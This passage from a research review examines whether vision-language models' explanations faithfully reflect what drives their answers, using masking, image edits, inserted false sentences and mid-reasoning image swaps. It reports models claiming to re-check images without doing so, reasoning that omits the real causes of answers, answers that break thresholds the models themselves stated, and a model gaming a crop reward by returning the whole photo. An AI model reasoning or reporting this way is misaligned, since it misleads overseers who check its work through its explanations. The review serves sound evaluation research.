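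In a new version from September 2026, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) correct this. They accept an unchanged answer if the rest of the photo still supports it and the new explanation no longer cites what was removed. They also discard edits that fail an automatic check. Their 300 photos include 80 driving scenes and 60 with questions about spatial relations. Scores ranged from 0.44 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, well short of 1. After the first edit, every model did better on its answers than on its explanations.

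In one of their examples, the model cited a racket's strings to explain its answer, and the editor replaced them with a solid surface like a paddle's. The model gave the same answer and cited the strings again. The new explanation is wrong about the edited photo, and it casts doubt on the original one because the model can apparently write about strings without seeing any. But the model may also have mistaken the solid surface for strings because of the racket's shape, in which case the new explanation would accurately describe what it perceived.

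A failure on this test is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but not always that the explanation is unfaithful. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a pass shows even less, only that the test found no inconsistency. A model might recognise the doctor by the hospital corridor behind him but always justify its answers with whatever the person is wearing. After the edit, it would still answer "doctor", describe the coat and the headphones correctly, and pass. The score thus largely measures whether a model describes an edited photo accurately. The test also has no matched control, so nobody can subtract the changes that an irrelevant edit would have caused.

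### Masking regions that people marked

*Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (Chaturvedi, Nair et al., December 2025) introduced Contrastive Region Masking, which compares a model's reasoning before and after masking part of an image. The study used 1,611 images from VisArgs, a dataset in which people marked the regions relevant to each question. Because people chose the regions, the test can show what an answer depends on, but not whether the model's own citations were right.

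The researchers also masked random regions that didn't overlap with the marked ones. The table shows how often the answer changed:

| Model | Marked region masked | Random region masked | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.8% | 26.7% | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 75.7% | 55.4% | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 58.0% | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.7% | 75.5% | 10.2 |

Chaturvedi and colleagues describe Qwen as the most sensitive to masking and Gemini as the most stable, but the differences suggest that Gemini's answers depended more on the relevant evidence than Qwen's did. Most of Qwen's answers changed wherever the mask was placed, while Gemini's changed more than twice as often when the mask covered something relevant as when it didn't.

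The rates of changed answers under random masks look too high to be real changes. The researchers counted an answer as changed if a text-similarity score fell below 0.90, which can happen when a model merely rewords the same answer. Their measure of disrupted reasoning is even weaker, because it barely differed between masking the marked region and masking a random one (79.1% and 79.0% for Gemini, and 95.6% in both cases for Qwen). An image counted as disrupted if any one step had changed, and the models wrote their steps with some randomness, so repeat runs on the untouched images might have produced similar rates. The study doesn't include such runs, so these figures can't show that the reasoning depended on the masked evidence.

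### Whether evidence supports the right answer

A flip rate measures how often answers change, but not whether the evidence made the answer it supports more likely. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (October 2026) addresses this with a photo of a boy holding a blue umbrella and a woman holding a red one. A close look at the woman's umbrella should make "red" more likely when the question is about her, but not when it is about the boy.

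The study covers visual evidence that researchers supply to a decision system, not explanations that a model writes. Its benchmark, CROSS-Bench, contains 28,000 multiple-choice problems, and a smaller set of 960 has altered versions. In one version, the evidence is about the wrong thing and should have no effect. In another, the question and the evidence change together, so the evidence should affect a different answer.

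The main measure is transfer. Suppose that evidence about the boy's umbrella raises the probability of "blue" by 30 percentage points. The question and the evidence then switch to the woman, and the probability of "red" ends up 15 points above its original level, so transfer is 15 / 30, or 0.5. If the probability of "blue" is still 3 points above its original level, another measure, leakage, is 3 / 30, or 0.1.

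Accuracy was a poor indicator of transfer or leakage. The most accurate method of combining the evidence in the comparison solved 84.6% of the problems, but its transfer was only 0.07 and its leakage was 0.66. The researchers' own system, RIVET, received the same evidence and solved 83.3%, with a transfer of 0.65 and a leakage of 0.21. When the researchers shuffled the links between pieces of evidence and the things they described, RIVET kept most of its gain in accuracy, but its transfer fell to 0.30.

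Evidence can therefore improve a system's answers even when the system no longer links the evidence to the person or object it describes. If a model cites the woman's red umbrella and removing the umbrella changes its answer about the boy, the model used the evidence it cited, but used it badly. This would correctly count as a success under the cite gap, because an explanation can be faithful even when the reasoning it describes is bad.

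### Chest X-rays

In medicine, a plausible but false citation could lead a doctor to trust a wrong diagnosis. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, tested six models on questions about chest X-rays. They made controlled changes to the text and to the images, some of which added misleading cues, and scored the explanations on three axes:

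- clinical fidelity, or whether the explanation is medically sound for the X-ray
- causal attribution, or whether it credits what influenced the answer
- confidence calibration, or whether its tone of certainty is justified

Four radiologists checked the automatic scoring. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two raters put all cases in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The scorer's agreement with the radiologists was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. Ignoring ties, 0.670 means that the scorer and a radiologist would put about five in six pairs of cases in the same order, while 0.091 is hardly better than chance. All three values were within the range of agreement among the radiologists themselves. At least two of the radiologists therefore agreed with each other no better than 0.091 on confidence,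 so the low value may be due to the question as much as to the scorer.

The proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and the open-source models 1.4%, although some open-source models answered just as accurately. Their fidelity scores were much closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. Explanations from the open-source models were therefore almost as likely to be medically sound, but they hardly ever identified what had influenced the answer. Even 25.0% is low for a hospital that wants to use explanations to check diagnoses. Moll and colleagues also found that cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did, and that an explanation could acknowledge a planted cue and still not fit the X-ray.

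*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) used edited X-rays to check attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's answer. A box drawn by a radiologist around the disease is not a reliable reference for checking these maps, because the model may have reached the right answer using another part of the image.

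The researchers therefore kept only cases where they could show that the box mattered to the model. They asked six small open-weight models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding and set aside the wrong answers. They then kept a case only if the model's answer changed when an image editor made for X-rays removed the finding from inside the box, and stayed the same when the editor instead altered everything outside the box.

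They report that only about 10% of the correct answers passed these checks, whether the models answered directly or reasoned step by step first. In one dataset, the share for direct answers ranged from 3.5% for Gemma 3 4B to 34% for MedGemma 4B, a version trained on medical data.

This does not show that the other 90% had nothing to do with the disease. Every question was about a finding that experts had marked, so the right answer was always yes, and a model could be correct every time by saying yes without looking. This probably explains much of Gemma's result, since Gemma was correct about 85% of the time in that dataset. In other cases, the editor may have left traces of the disease, or the evidence may have extended beyond the box. For example, doctors recognise an enlarged heart partly by comparing it with the width of the chest.

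For the cases that passed, Xiong and colleagues compared 11 existing attribution methods and one of their own, MedFocus. They scored each by the area that the highlighted region and the expert's box share, divided by the area that the two cover together. The table shows a selection for direct answers, with one column for each dataset:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
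| The model gives coordinates for its evidence | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| The model names its evidence and software outlines it | 37.6% | 8.3% | 21.8% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Sliding a black patch over the image | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

The first row is the most relevant to written explanations, because it shows the results of asking a model where its evidence was. The coordinates the models gave were nearly useless. They scored lower than even gradient-weighted attention, which combines two kinds of measurement from inside the model and highlighted so much of each X-ray that it almost always included the whole box. The models did much better when they could name a region in words, though the resulting outlines were also broad. Small models are often poor at giving coordinates, so some may have relied on the right region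 without being able to say where it was.

MedFocus blacks out one part of the anatomy in the image at a time, such as the heart or the left lung, and measures how much less likely the model's original output becomes. It reports the part with the largest effect. It can also measure this effect for each word of the written reasoning, which shows whether a phrase about the heart depends on that part of the image.

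In one example, four models correctly answered that an X-ray showed surgical metalwork in the bone. The metalwork was near the left shoulder, and two MedGemma models described metal there. Gemma 3 4B instead described a thin white line running from the breastbone towards the ribs and concluded that it was a metal plate. An ordinary benchmark would count all four answers as correct and would not detect this difference.

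### Masks and edits as unnatural inputs

When a black rectangle masks part of an image, the model can still see the rectangle. Chaturvedi and colleagues give an example from an advertisement in which a boy on a sofa looks at a panda with a laptop. After they masked the panda, the model described a large black rectangle in front of the sofa, decided that it was probably a television, and answered that the boy was looking at a TV. The answer changed when the evidence was removed, but the mask had supplied a reason for the new answer.

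*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in systems that only label images. When the researchers blacked out parts of a flatworm photo, ResNet-50, an older kind of network, gave labels such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle". It made such mistakes whether the removed parts were important or unimportant. Explanations based on how masking changed its output were almost as inconsistent as random ones.

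Jain and colleagues tested a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches, and found that it did much better when they deleted some patches than when they painted them black. With patches deleted, it usually kept its answer or chose a related one. Many vision-language models also process images as patches, so someone with access to a model's internals could try deleting patches too. With a commercial model, an experimenter can usually change only the picture.

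Inpainting software fills the removed region with realistic content instead of leaving a black rectangle. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) reports that inpainted images stay closer to the original dataset than masked images do, and *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends inpainting for much the same reason.

Image editors often change more than the experimenter intended. The automatic check by Ding and colleagues accepts an edit if more than 10% of the pixels in the target area change and fewer than 30% of those outside it do. If the target fills 5% of a photo, an edit could pass after changing more than five times as many pixels outside the target as inside it. Replacing an object also adds a cue. If the editor turns a yellow tram into a white bus and the model stops answering "Lisbon", the reason may be the missing tram or a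 bus that suggests another city. Filling the space with empty street would better isolate the effect of removing the tram.

Realistic edits don't always work better. Xiong and colleagues tried both kinds of edit with MedFocus, which identified the expert's region more accurately with black boxes than with inpainting (average scores of 37.9% and 32.3%). The original answer's average probability was 0.22 when they blacked out the region MedFocus had chosen, compared with 0.57 when they blacked out an equally large region elsewhere as a control.

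This kind of control is the best reply to the objection that masks are unnatural, because both images contain the same amount of black. Masking itself can have a large effect. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy masked the named objects on every frame, the control changed more than half as many answers as the real test. The control can't remove the problem entirely, because a black rectangle looks like a television in front of a sofa but not in the treetops. Results that hold up under both masks and inpainting, each with its own control, would be more convincing than results from either method alone.

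### Dependence that bypasses the written reasoning

Uppaal and colleagues describe two routes from the image to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one direct. Even a perfect edit can't distinguish them, because removing the tram would change the answer in both cases.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy found that models' answers depended on relevant visual evidence about as much without written reasoning as with it, which suggests that models can use this evidence without writing out their reasoning. They masked the evidence that CLEVRER's annotations mark as relevant and compared models that write out their reasoning with models that don't. The gap between this mask and its control was 6.2 to 9.4 points for the models that reason in writing. For the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gave only answers, the gap was 6.3 points, and it was 9.7 to 11.9 points after training that rewarded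 the model for correct answers.

A reader can learn from a large cite gap which parts of a photo influenced the answer, whether or not that influence passed through the written steps. But a reader who hopes to catch errors by following the argument also needs the answer to depend on those steps.

One of the researchers also read 100 explanations that two of the models wrote for NExT-QA and judged whether the steps, if true, would support the answer. The steps supported the answer in 63 cases and pointed to the opposite answer in 3. In the other 34, they were irrelevant to the answer, so the model must have based it on something it hadn't written down. Explanations supported right answers (50 of 79) about as often as wrong ones (13 of 21), so a supportive explanation was no sign that the answer was correct.

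## Changing the written reasoning, or the image, partway through

To test whether a model's sentence about a yellow tram in a photo affected its answer, an experimenter has to change the sentence rather than remove the tram from the photo. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can stop it partway through its reasoning, alter the text or replace the image, and let it continue. If the experimenter changes "yellow tram" to "red tram" in the reasoning but keeps the same photo, the answer can follow either the text or the photo.

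Lanham and colleagues made similar edits to text-only chains of reasoning in 2023. Images add a complication because an answer can depend heavily on the written reasoning even when that reasoning no longer matches the picture.

### Corrupting the text and the crops separately

Some models can zoom in while they reason. The model selects a region of the photo, software returns an enlarged crop, and the crop becomes part of the reasoning alongside the text. This kind of explanation seems unusually easy to check because readers can see the evidence.

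Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small details in very large photos. In one experiment, GPT-4o inserted a single mistake into the written text, such as a wrong colour. In the other, software replaced the crops with crops from elsewhere in the photo. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points on three sets of questions:

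| Model and what changed | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, text | −13.09 | −13.25 | −9.00 |
| DeepEyes, crops | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, text | −8.20 | −4.51 | −3.16 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, crops | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

All the changes for text, but none of those for crops, were statistically significant. Replacing the crops with random noise made just as little difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual part of their reasoning.

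The comparison between changing the text and changing the image is uneven. The models still had the original photo, so a bad crop didn't remove the evidence, much as masking a baby in three frames of a video left it visible in the others. If the text already described what the first crop had shown, the model could also rely on that description. GPT-4o's mistakes in the text supported a particular wrong answer, while the replacement crops usually showed something irrelevant. A doctored crop showing the object in the wrong colour would be a closer match. Even the mistakes in the text lowered accuracy by only 3 to 13 points, so most answers stayed the same after either kind of change.

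A second set of measurements gives better evidence that the crops don't always reflect the cues the models use. GPT-4o judged whether the crops supported the model's answer, which Liu and colleagues call relevance. It also tried to answer the question from the crops alone, and its success rate is the sufficiency score. On V* Bench, DeepEyes scored 50.0% for relevance and 59.4% for sufficiency, and Pixel-Reasoner scored 26.2% and 41.0%. Yet the models answered 89.0% and 87.4% of the same questions correctly. So for at least about 30% of the questions with DeepEyes and 46% with Pixel-Reasoner, the model answered correctly but GPT-4o could not get the answer from the crops. People who labelled the same material gave similar sufficiency scores, 56.5% and 43.7%.

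### Rewarding the crop instead of its content

Liu and colleagues blame the training rewards. Reinforcement learning rewarded these models for correct answers and for including crops in the right format, but not for choosing useful crops. A model could therefore get the full reward by cropping an arbitrary region and answering correctly from the text or the original photo.

They tested this by training copies of one model under different rewards. Sufficiency on V* Bench was 28.8% when the reward covered only the answer and the format, and 7.9% when the reward also encouraged the model to zoom in. That supports their account, at least for this model.

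Their own method adds a term for the content of the crops:

reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × s × m

Here s is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 if it can't. The average size of the crops across several attempts at the question, divided by their size in this attempt, gives m, so smaller crops give a larger m. Because the formula multiplies s by m, a tiny but useless crop earns no extra reward. Without the size term, the model learned to return the entire photo as a crop, usually twice, whereas with it the crops covered about 4% of the photo on average.

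The new reward raised relevance on V* Bench to 61.3% and sufficiency to 75.9%. Some improvement was expected, since the training rewarded almost the same thing that the sufficiency score measures. These higher scores don't establish that the answers depend on the crops. After training, wrong crops lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 3.66 points on V* Bench, but the drops of 0.63 and 1.66 points on the other two sets were not significant. Mistakes in the text lowered accuracy by about 17 or 18 points on all three. The training therefore seems to have made the answers somewhat more dependent on the crops and much more dependent on the text.

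### One false sentence at the start

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, kept the image unchanged, inserted one false sentence about it at the start of the model's reasoning, and let the model continue freely. In one example, Kimi-VL-A3B correctly answered that a cap was black, but it answered red when its reasoning opened with the claim that the cap was red.

The test has 3,000 items, made up of 1,000 questions about photos, 1,000 about charts and 1,000 maths problems printed as images. Lyu and colleagues gave them to ten open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they counted only the items it had answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. As a control, they inserted a neutral sentence in which the model announces that it will examine the image carefully. The figures are averages over the ten models:

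| | Photos | Charts | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after the neutral sentence | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Correct after a false sentence | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Gave the answer that the false sentence implied | 46.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Correct after a false sentence, with text replacing the image | 85.7% | 78.7% | 86.9% |

Inserting a sentence did little harm in itself, but a false sentence about a photo misled the models almost half the time. The models differed greatly: Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84.0% of the photo questions and ERNIE-4.5-VL on 16.2%. Doubt about the image doesn't explain the errors, because average recovery was only 47.5% even on photo questions where a model had given the right answer a probability of at least 99%.

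The last row covers items that a model could solve in both forms. For photos, the replacement text was a description of the scene that included the relevant detail among many others. The researchers checked 500 of these descriptions and had to add the detail to 110, which may have made it easier to spot. On the other 390, recovery was still 30.5 points higher with text than with the photo. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, recovered more often from photos than from text.

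Part of the advantage of text may be that the contradiction is already in words. A model with "the hair is long" in its reasoning can compare that phrase with "short-haired" in a description. With a photo, it must first judge the hair's length, and the sentence already in its reasoning may influence that judgement.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that models recover more often on charts and maths because a false number conflicts with other printed numbers or leads to an odd result, whereas a wrong colour for a cap does neither.

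### Who seems to have said it

Models recovered from the false sentence less often when it began with "Looking at the image", a phrase that would probably reassure a reader. Average recovery fell from 46% to 34% on 500 photo questions and from 80% to 56% on 500 maths problems. In one problem, the image showed the equation 2⁸ = 4ˣ and the inserted sentence gave the exponent on the left as 10. MiMo-VL-7B used the correct exponent when the sentence stood alone, but the false one when the phrase was added.

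The researchers also moved the false sentence into the user's question. On 250 photo questions, average recovery rose only from 47% to 52%, but individual models changed much more, and in opposite directions. Kimi-VL-A3B recovered on 17% of its items when the sentence was in its own reasoning and 64% when it came from the user. ERNIE-4.5-VL went from 15% to 62%. Gemma-4-26B, the best at correcting its own reasoning, dropped from 84% to 37%. A sycophancy test like the one Islam and colleagues used therefore can't show how well a model will catch its own mistakes.

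### Attending to the object and still getting it wrong

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the misled models had stopped using the image by measuring how much attention four models gave the visual tokens just after the false sentence. In nine of twelve comparisons, they found no clear difference between responses that recovered and responses that didn't. MiMo-VL-7B's attention was almost four times as dense on the object in question as on the rest of the photo, whether or not it recovered. For InternVL3.5-8B, the ratio was about 3.1 when it recovered and 1.5 when it didn't.

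*Seeing but Not Believing* reports a similar mismatch, in which models often attend to the right evidence but give a wrong answer. Attention shows where a model could be getting information but doesn't show how the model uses it, so blocking the attention would be a stronger test.

The written reasoning rarely mentioned the conflict. Two language models labelled a sample of 3,000 responses, and by their counts only 2% to 7% of the responses that ended in the false answer mentioned that the image contradicted it. More surprisingly, 55% to 61% of the correct responses used the true fact without mentioning the false sentence, so their reasoning still contained a false claim that the model never withdrew.

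Sometimes the model's final answer contradicted its reasoning. In 2,914 responses, the model explicitly settled on the false answer in its reasoning, but in 742 of them it then gave the correct one. The reverse happened only 22 times.

### Three attempts to make models check

Lyu and colleagues compared three remedies. The first strengthened the model's attention to the image while it wrote. They tried this in two ways on two models, and recovery changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, so the extra attention helped little.

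The second was to follow the false sentence with "Let me check this condition against the image." This raised recovery on photos for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points, and for some models it helped more on charts. But it also led some models to abandon correct answers. When the inserted sentence about a chart was true, Qwen3.6-35B kept only 79.6% of its correct answers after the added prompt, and its recovery from false sentences on charts fell by 14.5 points.

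Training worked best. The researchers fine-tuned InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B on examples in which the reasoning opens with a false sentence, checks it against the image and corrects it. A control group of models trained on the same questions with true sentences:

| Recovery after a false sentence | InternVL3.5-8B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.1% | 70.3% |
| Trained on true sentences | 69.6% | 58.8% |
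| Trained on corrections | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Trained on corrections, new wording | 87.3% | 82.8% |

The training examples had not included the new wording, "Looking at the image". The models also remained more than 93% accurate when the sentence was true, so they had not simply learned to reject whatever came first. But the test questions came from the same three collections as the training questions, and the false sentence was always at the start. An error in the middle of a long argument might be harder to catch.

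### Replacing the image during a second look

Reasoning models often write that they are going to look at the image again. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether such statements lead to any checking. They call the method VisualSwap:

1. The model reasons about one image and reaches an answer.
2. The researchers append a line such as "Wait, let me check the image again" and replace the image with a similar one that has a different correct answer.
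3. The model continues, and its answer counts as correct only if it fits the new image.

They used 800 pairs of images, mostly mathematical figures, charts and diagrams, and 15 open-weight models. The table compares models that come in two versions, an "instruct" version that usually answers more directly and a "thinking" version that reasons at length first. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy on the new image alone, and the second is the accuracy after the swap:

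| Model | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% → 46.6% | 76.0% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% → 61.8% | 84.9% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% → 61.3% | 88.8% → 34.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3% → 29.0% | 79.9% → 19.6% |

The thinking versions did better when they started from scratch and worse after the swap. Larger models did not handle the swap better. Accuracy fell as the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning, which suggests that long reasoning is part of the problem. But later parts of the reasoning are also more likely to state the conclusion, so length is not the only thing that changes.

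The model never had both images at once. After the swap, it processed the new image together with text about the old one, so it would be misleading to describe this as a failure to notice that the image had changed. Its task was much like the one that Lyu and colleagues set, but with a long, detailed false account instead of a single sentence.

The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B did much better when the instruction to check again came as a new message from the user. It scored 85.4%, close to its score on the new image alone. The old reasoning was still there in full, so the model could use the new image but usually didn't when continuing its own text. Attention to the image also rose about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own statement. Someone who doubts an answer should probably ask the model to look again, even if the model has written that it already did.

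*Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) tests whether a model answers from the image or from its earlier reasoning. When the two imply different numbers, the follow-up question asks for double the number or the number plus one. The model can't answer by repeating an earlier sentence, and its answer shows which number it started from.

When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention to the image after the swap, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, where the same idea failed. But the tests used different models and tasks, and Shi and colleagues changed attention in every layer rather than only the middle ones. Neither team tried both tests on the same model, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

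### When two looks disagree

The tests so far rely on material that researchers supplied. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead studies contradictions that models produce themselves. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly wrote that a beach sign pointed left but later wrote that all the signs pointed right, and its answer matched the second statement.

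Across four models and four benchmarks, 42% of the reasoning texts contained at least one such conflict, not counting cases where the model openly corrected itself. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the conflicts, and people who checked 800 of the texts agreed with it on 98.7% of them.

Looking again did not make the descriptions more accurate. From one look to the next, a correct statement became wrong 4.2% of the time and a wrong one became correct 4.0% of the time. The answers still tended to follow the later statement. When a wrong statement followed a correct one, the answer agreed with the wrong one in 68.9% of cases and with the correct one in 24.6%.

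This pattern alone doesn't prove that the order matters, because the model may already have been leaning towards an answer when it wrote the later statement. Ma and colleagues therefore took one correct and one wrong statement from each text, added both to the end in one order or the other, and let the model answer:

| Added at the end | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Correct, then wrong | 20.9% |
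| Wrong, then correct | 82.8% |
| Correct, then an unrelated statement | 89.4% |
| Wrong, then an unrelated statement | 13.9% |
| Correct, then wrong, then a note that they disagree | 66.6% |
| Wrong, then correct, then a note that they disagree | 81.8% |

The first two rows contain the same statements, so their order must account for the difference. A person reading two conflicting statements might also take the second as a correction. That would make sense if later looks were more reliable, but in these models they were not.

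A note that pointed out the disagreement, without revealing which statement was right, removed most of the effect of order. Ma and colleagues used this finding to build a system called PINC. Two small text-only models search the finished reasoning for conflicts, and if they find one, the main model receives a note about it and continues. PINC raised accuracy by 8.4 points on questions whose reasoning had contained conflicts in the earlier analysis, and by 4.1 points overall. A general reminder to look for conflicts, added every time, raised overall accuracy by only 0.3 points.

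Readers can also look for contradictions. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 65.8% of the questions in the conflict group correctly, compared with 90.5% of the rest. Hard questions may cause both the conflicts and the errors, but a contradiction would still be a useful warning.

### Dependence on the words and dependence on the image

In all these experiments except the one with crops, answers often followed the written text when it disagreed with the image. The reasoning was faithful in the sense that it affected the answer, rather than being added after the model had settled on one. But this also means that a false sentence in the reasoning can override what a clear photo shows.

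Whether this is a problem depends on where the words came from. Suppose an experimenter tests two models on 100 street photos and counts how many answers change:

| Change | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the tram with a bus before the model writes anything | 60 | 5 |
| Replace the tram with a bus after the reasoning is complete | 5 | 5 |
| Change "tram" to "bus" in the finished reasoning | 55 | 55 |

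In the first model, the written reasoning depends on the image and the answer depends on the reasoning, so a reader can follow the argument from the photo to the city. The second model's answer depends just as much on its reasoning, but that reasoning hardly depends on the photo. The model may have copied "tram" from the user's question. An experiment that edits only the reasoning can't distinguish the two models, and neither can one that replaces the image only at the end.

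In the VisualSwap tests, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B answered between 84% and 89% of the questions correctly for either image when it started afresh, so its reasoning did depend on the image at first. Once it had written that reasoning, it mostly kept to it, like the first model in the table. The clearest fault in the reasoning is the sentence about checking the image again, because the check it describes had little or no effect. A mistake in the first reading will therefore often remain.

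The small effect of wrong crops can be interpreted the same way. The original photo may have influenced the answer through the text, even if the crops did nothing. The low relevance and sufficiency scores are a more serious problem, because they show that the crops often could not have supported the answer.

In the false-sentence test, a model's reasoning can be more faithful when its answer is wrong than when it is right. If the model accepts the false sentence that the cap is red and answers red, its reasoning correctly reports what led to the answer, though a reader would wrongly assume that the model got the colour from the photo. If the model gives the right colour without mentioning the error, its reasoning is a worse guide to how it reached the answer.

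### Inserted sentences and a model's own

An inserted sentence differs somewhat from a mistake the model makes itself. Kimi-VL-A3B's internal state presumably favoured black before the model received the sentence about a red cap. In a natural error, the model would have misread the cap, so its internal state would agree with the false sentence, and recovery might be even harder than in the experiment. On the other hand, a bare statement at the start of the reasoning is unusual, and a model may treat it as information supplied with the question.

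The way the false sentence is presented seems to matter. When Lyu and colleagues presented it as a condition given by the problem, recovery on photos fell by 40.4 points for InternVL3.5-8B and rose by 37.6 points for Kimi-VL-A3B, so the 50% average applies only to one wording in one position. Item selection also affects the main figures, which leave out the items on which a true sentence disrupted the model. ERNIE-4.5-VL, for example, answered 79.4% of all the photo questions correctly with nothing inserted, but only 70.6% after a true sentence.

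The other two studies came closer to ordinary reasoning. Shi and colleagues found that their models produced phrases about checking again in 87% to 97% of responses, although the instruct versions did so only when prompted. When they swapped the image at those points, accuracy was about as low as before, or lower. Ma and colleagues used statements that the models had written about the same image, and rewording them hardly changed the results. Their experiment was still artificial, since it repeated two statements just before the answer, but its results suggest the same conclusion as the conflicts in the unedited texts.

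These studies don't include the strongest commercial models. The makers of those models generally don't let outsiders insert text into the hidden reasoning or replace an image partway through, which is why Shi and colleagues left them out. Among open-weight models, larger ones did no better in VisualSwap, but in the Qwen3.5 family the rate of recovery from a false sentence about a photo rose from 14% at 2 billion parameters to 50% at 35 billion.

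## Comparing a stated rule with later decisions, in models and in people

Outsiders usually can't edit the hidden reasoning of a commercial model, but they can ask the model for a rule and check whether its answers follow it. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models how much of an object must be a certain colour for the object to count as that colour, then asked them for the colour of drawings whose exact colour coverage the researchers knew. They also put the same questions to people, which allows a rare comparison with the models.

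### A rule with no right answer

Most tests so far used questions with a correct answer, and several kept only the questions that the model had got right. With such questions, it can be hard to tell whether a model departed from its reasoning or found the problem difficult. A colour threshold has no correct value. One person may call an apple red at 30% coverage and another at 70%, so a test can only check whether the answers fit the stated threshold. Recognising red or blue is also easy for current models.

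Following the rule is somewhat harder than naming a colour, because the model also has to judge how much of the drawing is coloured. Nemitz and colleagues therefore tested that ability separately.

If X is the stated threshold and Y is the share of the object that is coloured, an answer follows the rule when it is

the colour, if Y ≥ X, or "white", if Y < X

Suppose a model states a threshold of 50% and then gets an apple that is 20% red. The rule requires "white", so the answer "red" breaks it. The same answer would have followed the rule if the model had stated a threshold of 20% or lower. In one response that the researchers print, a GPT-5 model states a threshold of 50%, writes that most of the apple's pixels are white, and answers "red" anyway.

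The dataset, Graded Color Attribution, has about 19,000 images made from black-and-white line drawings. Software coloured small square patches in random order until they covered a set share of the object, at one of 13 levels from 0% to 100%. Some drawings show familiar objects, either in their usual colour, such as a red ant, or in an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry. The rest are plain shapes such as pentagons, which have no usual colour. If a model answers partly from world knowledge, as models do when they describe images they were not given, it should treat the objects differently from the shapes.

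The study came out in April 2026 and tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers asked for the rule in four ways: before showing any image, after showing the image but before asking for the colour, in the same reply as the colour, and after the model had named the colour.

### Broken rules

Nemitz and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with strong colour associations. That figure probably describes the worst coverage levels rather than all the images. Above 55% coverage, the models almost always named the colour, as a 50% threshold requires. A model with that threshold could therefore break its rule only at the six levels below 50%, which make up 46% of the images, too few for an overall rate of nearly 60%.

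An appendix gives averages over a wider range. The first three columns of figures below show the gap, in percentage points, between how often a model named the colour and how often its rule required it to. The last column shows how much the stated threshold rose, on a fitted line, as coverage of objects in their usual colour went from 0% to 100%.

| Model | Gap, usual colour | Gap, unusual colour | Gap, shapes | Rise in threshold |
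|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 | 27.7 |

Every model followed its rule least well on objects in their usual colour. GPT-5-mini, Haiku and Qwen called most familiar objects coloured when the colour covered only 10% of the object. They also named a colour for 15% to 25% of the objects that had no colour, but never for shapes that had none. Opus never named a colour for uncoloured objects or shapes.

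Nemitz and colleagues attribute the broken rules to world knowledge. That could explain why a model calls a nearly white apple red, but it less easily explains why a model calls a nearly white strawberry blue, since knowing that strawberries are red gives no reason to say "blue". The researchers suggest that recognising the object is enough to make its usual colour compete with what the image shows. Another possibility is that a model treats the white parts of a strawberry drawing as not yet coloured in, but treats a white pentagon as white. The object drawings also had more lines and grey areas, which covered about 34% of the objects on average before colouring, compared with 14% of the shapes. For GPT-5, though, the gap was almost the same for unusual colours as for shapes.

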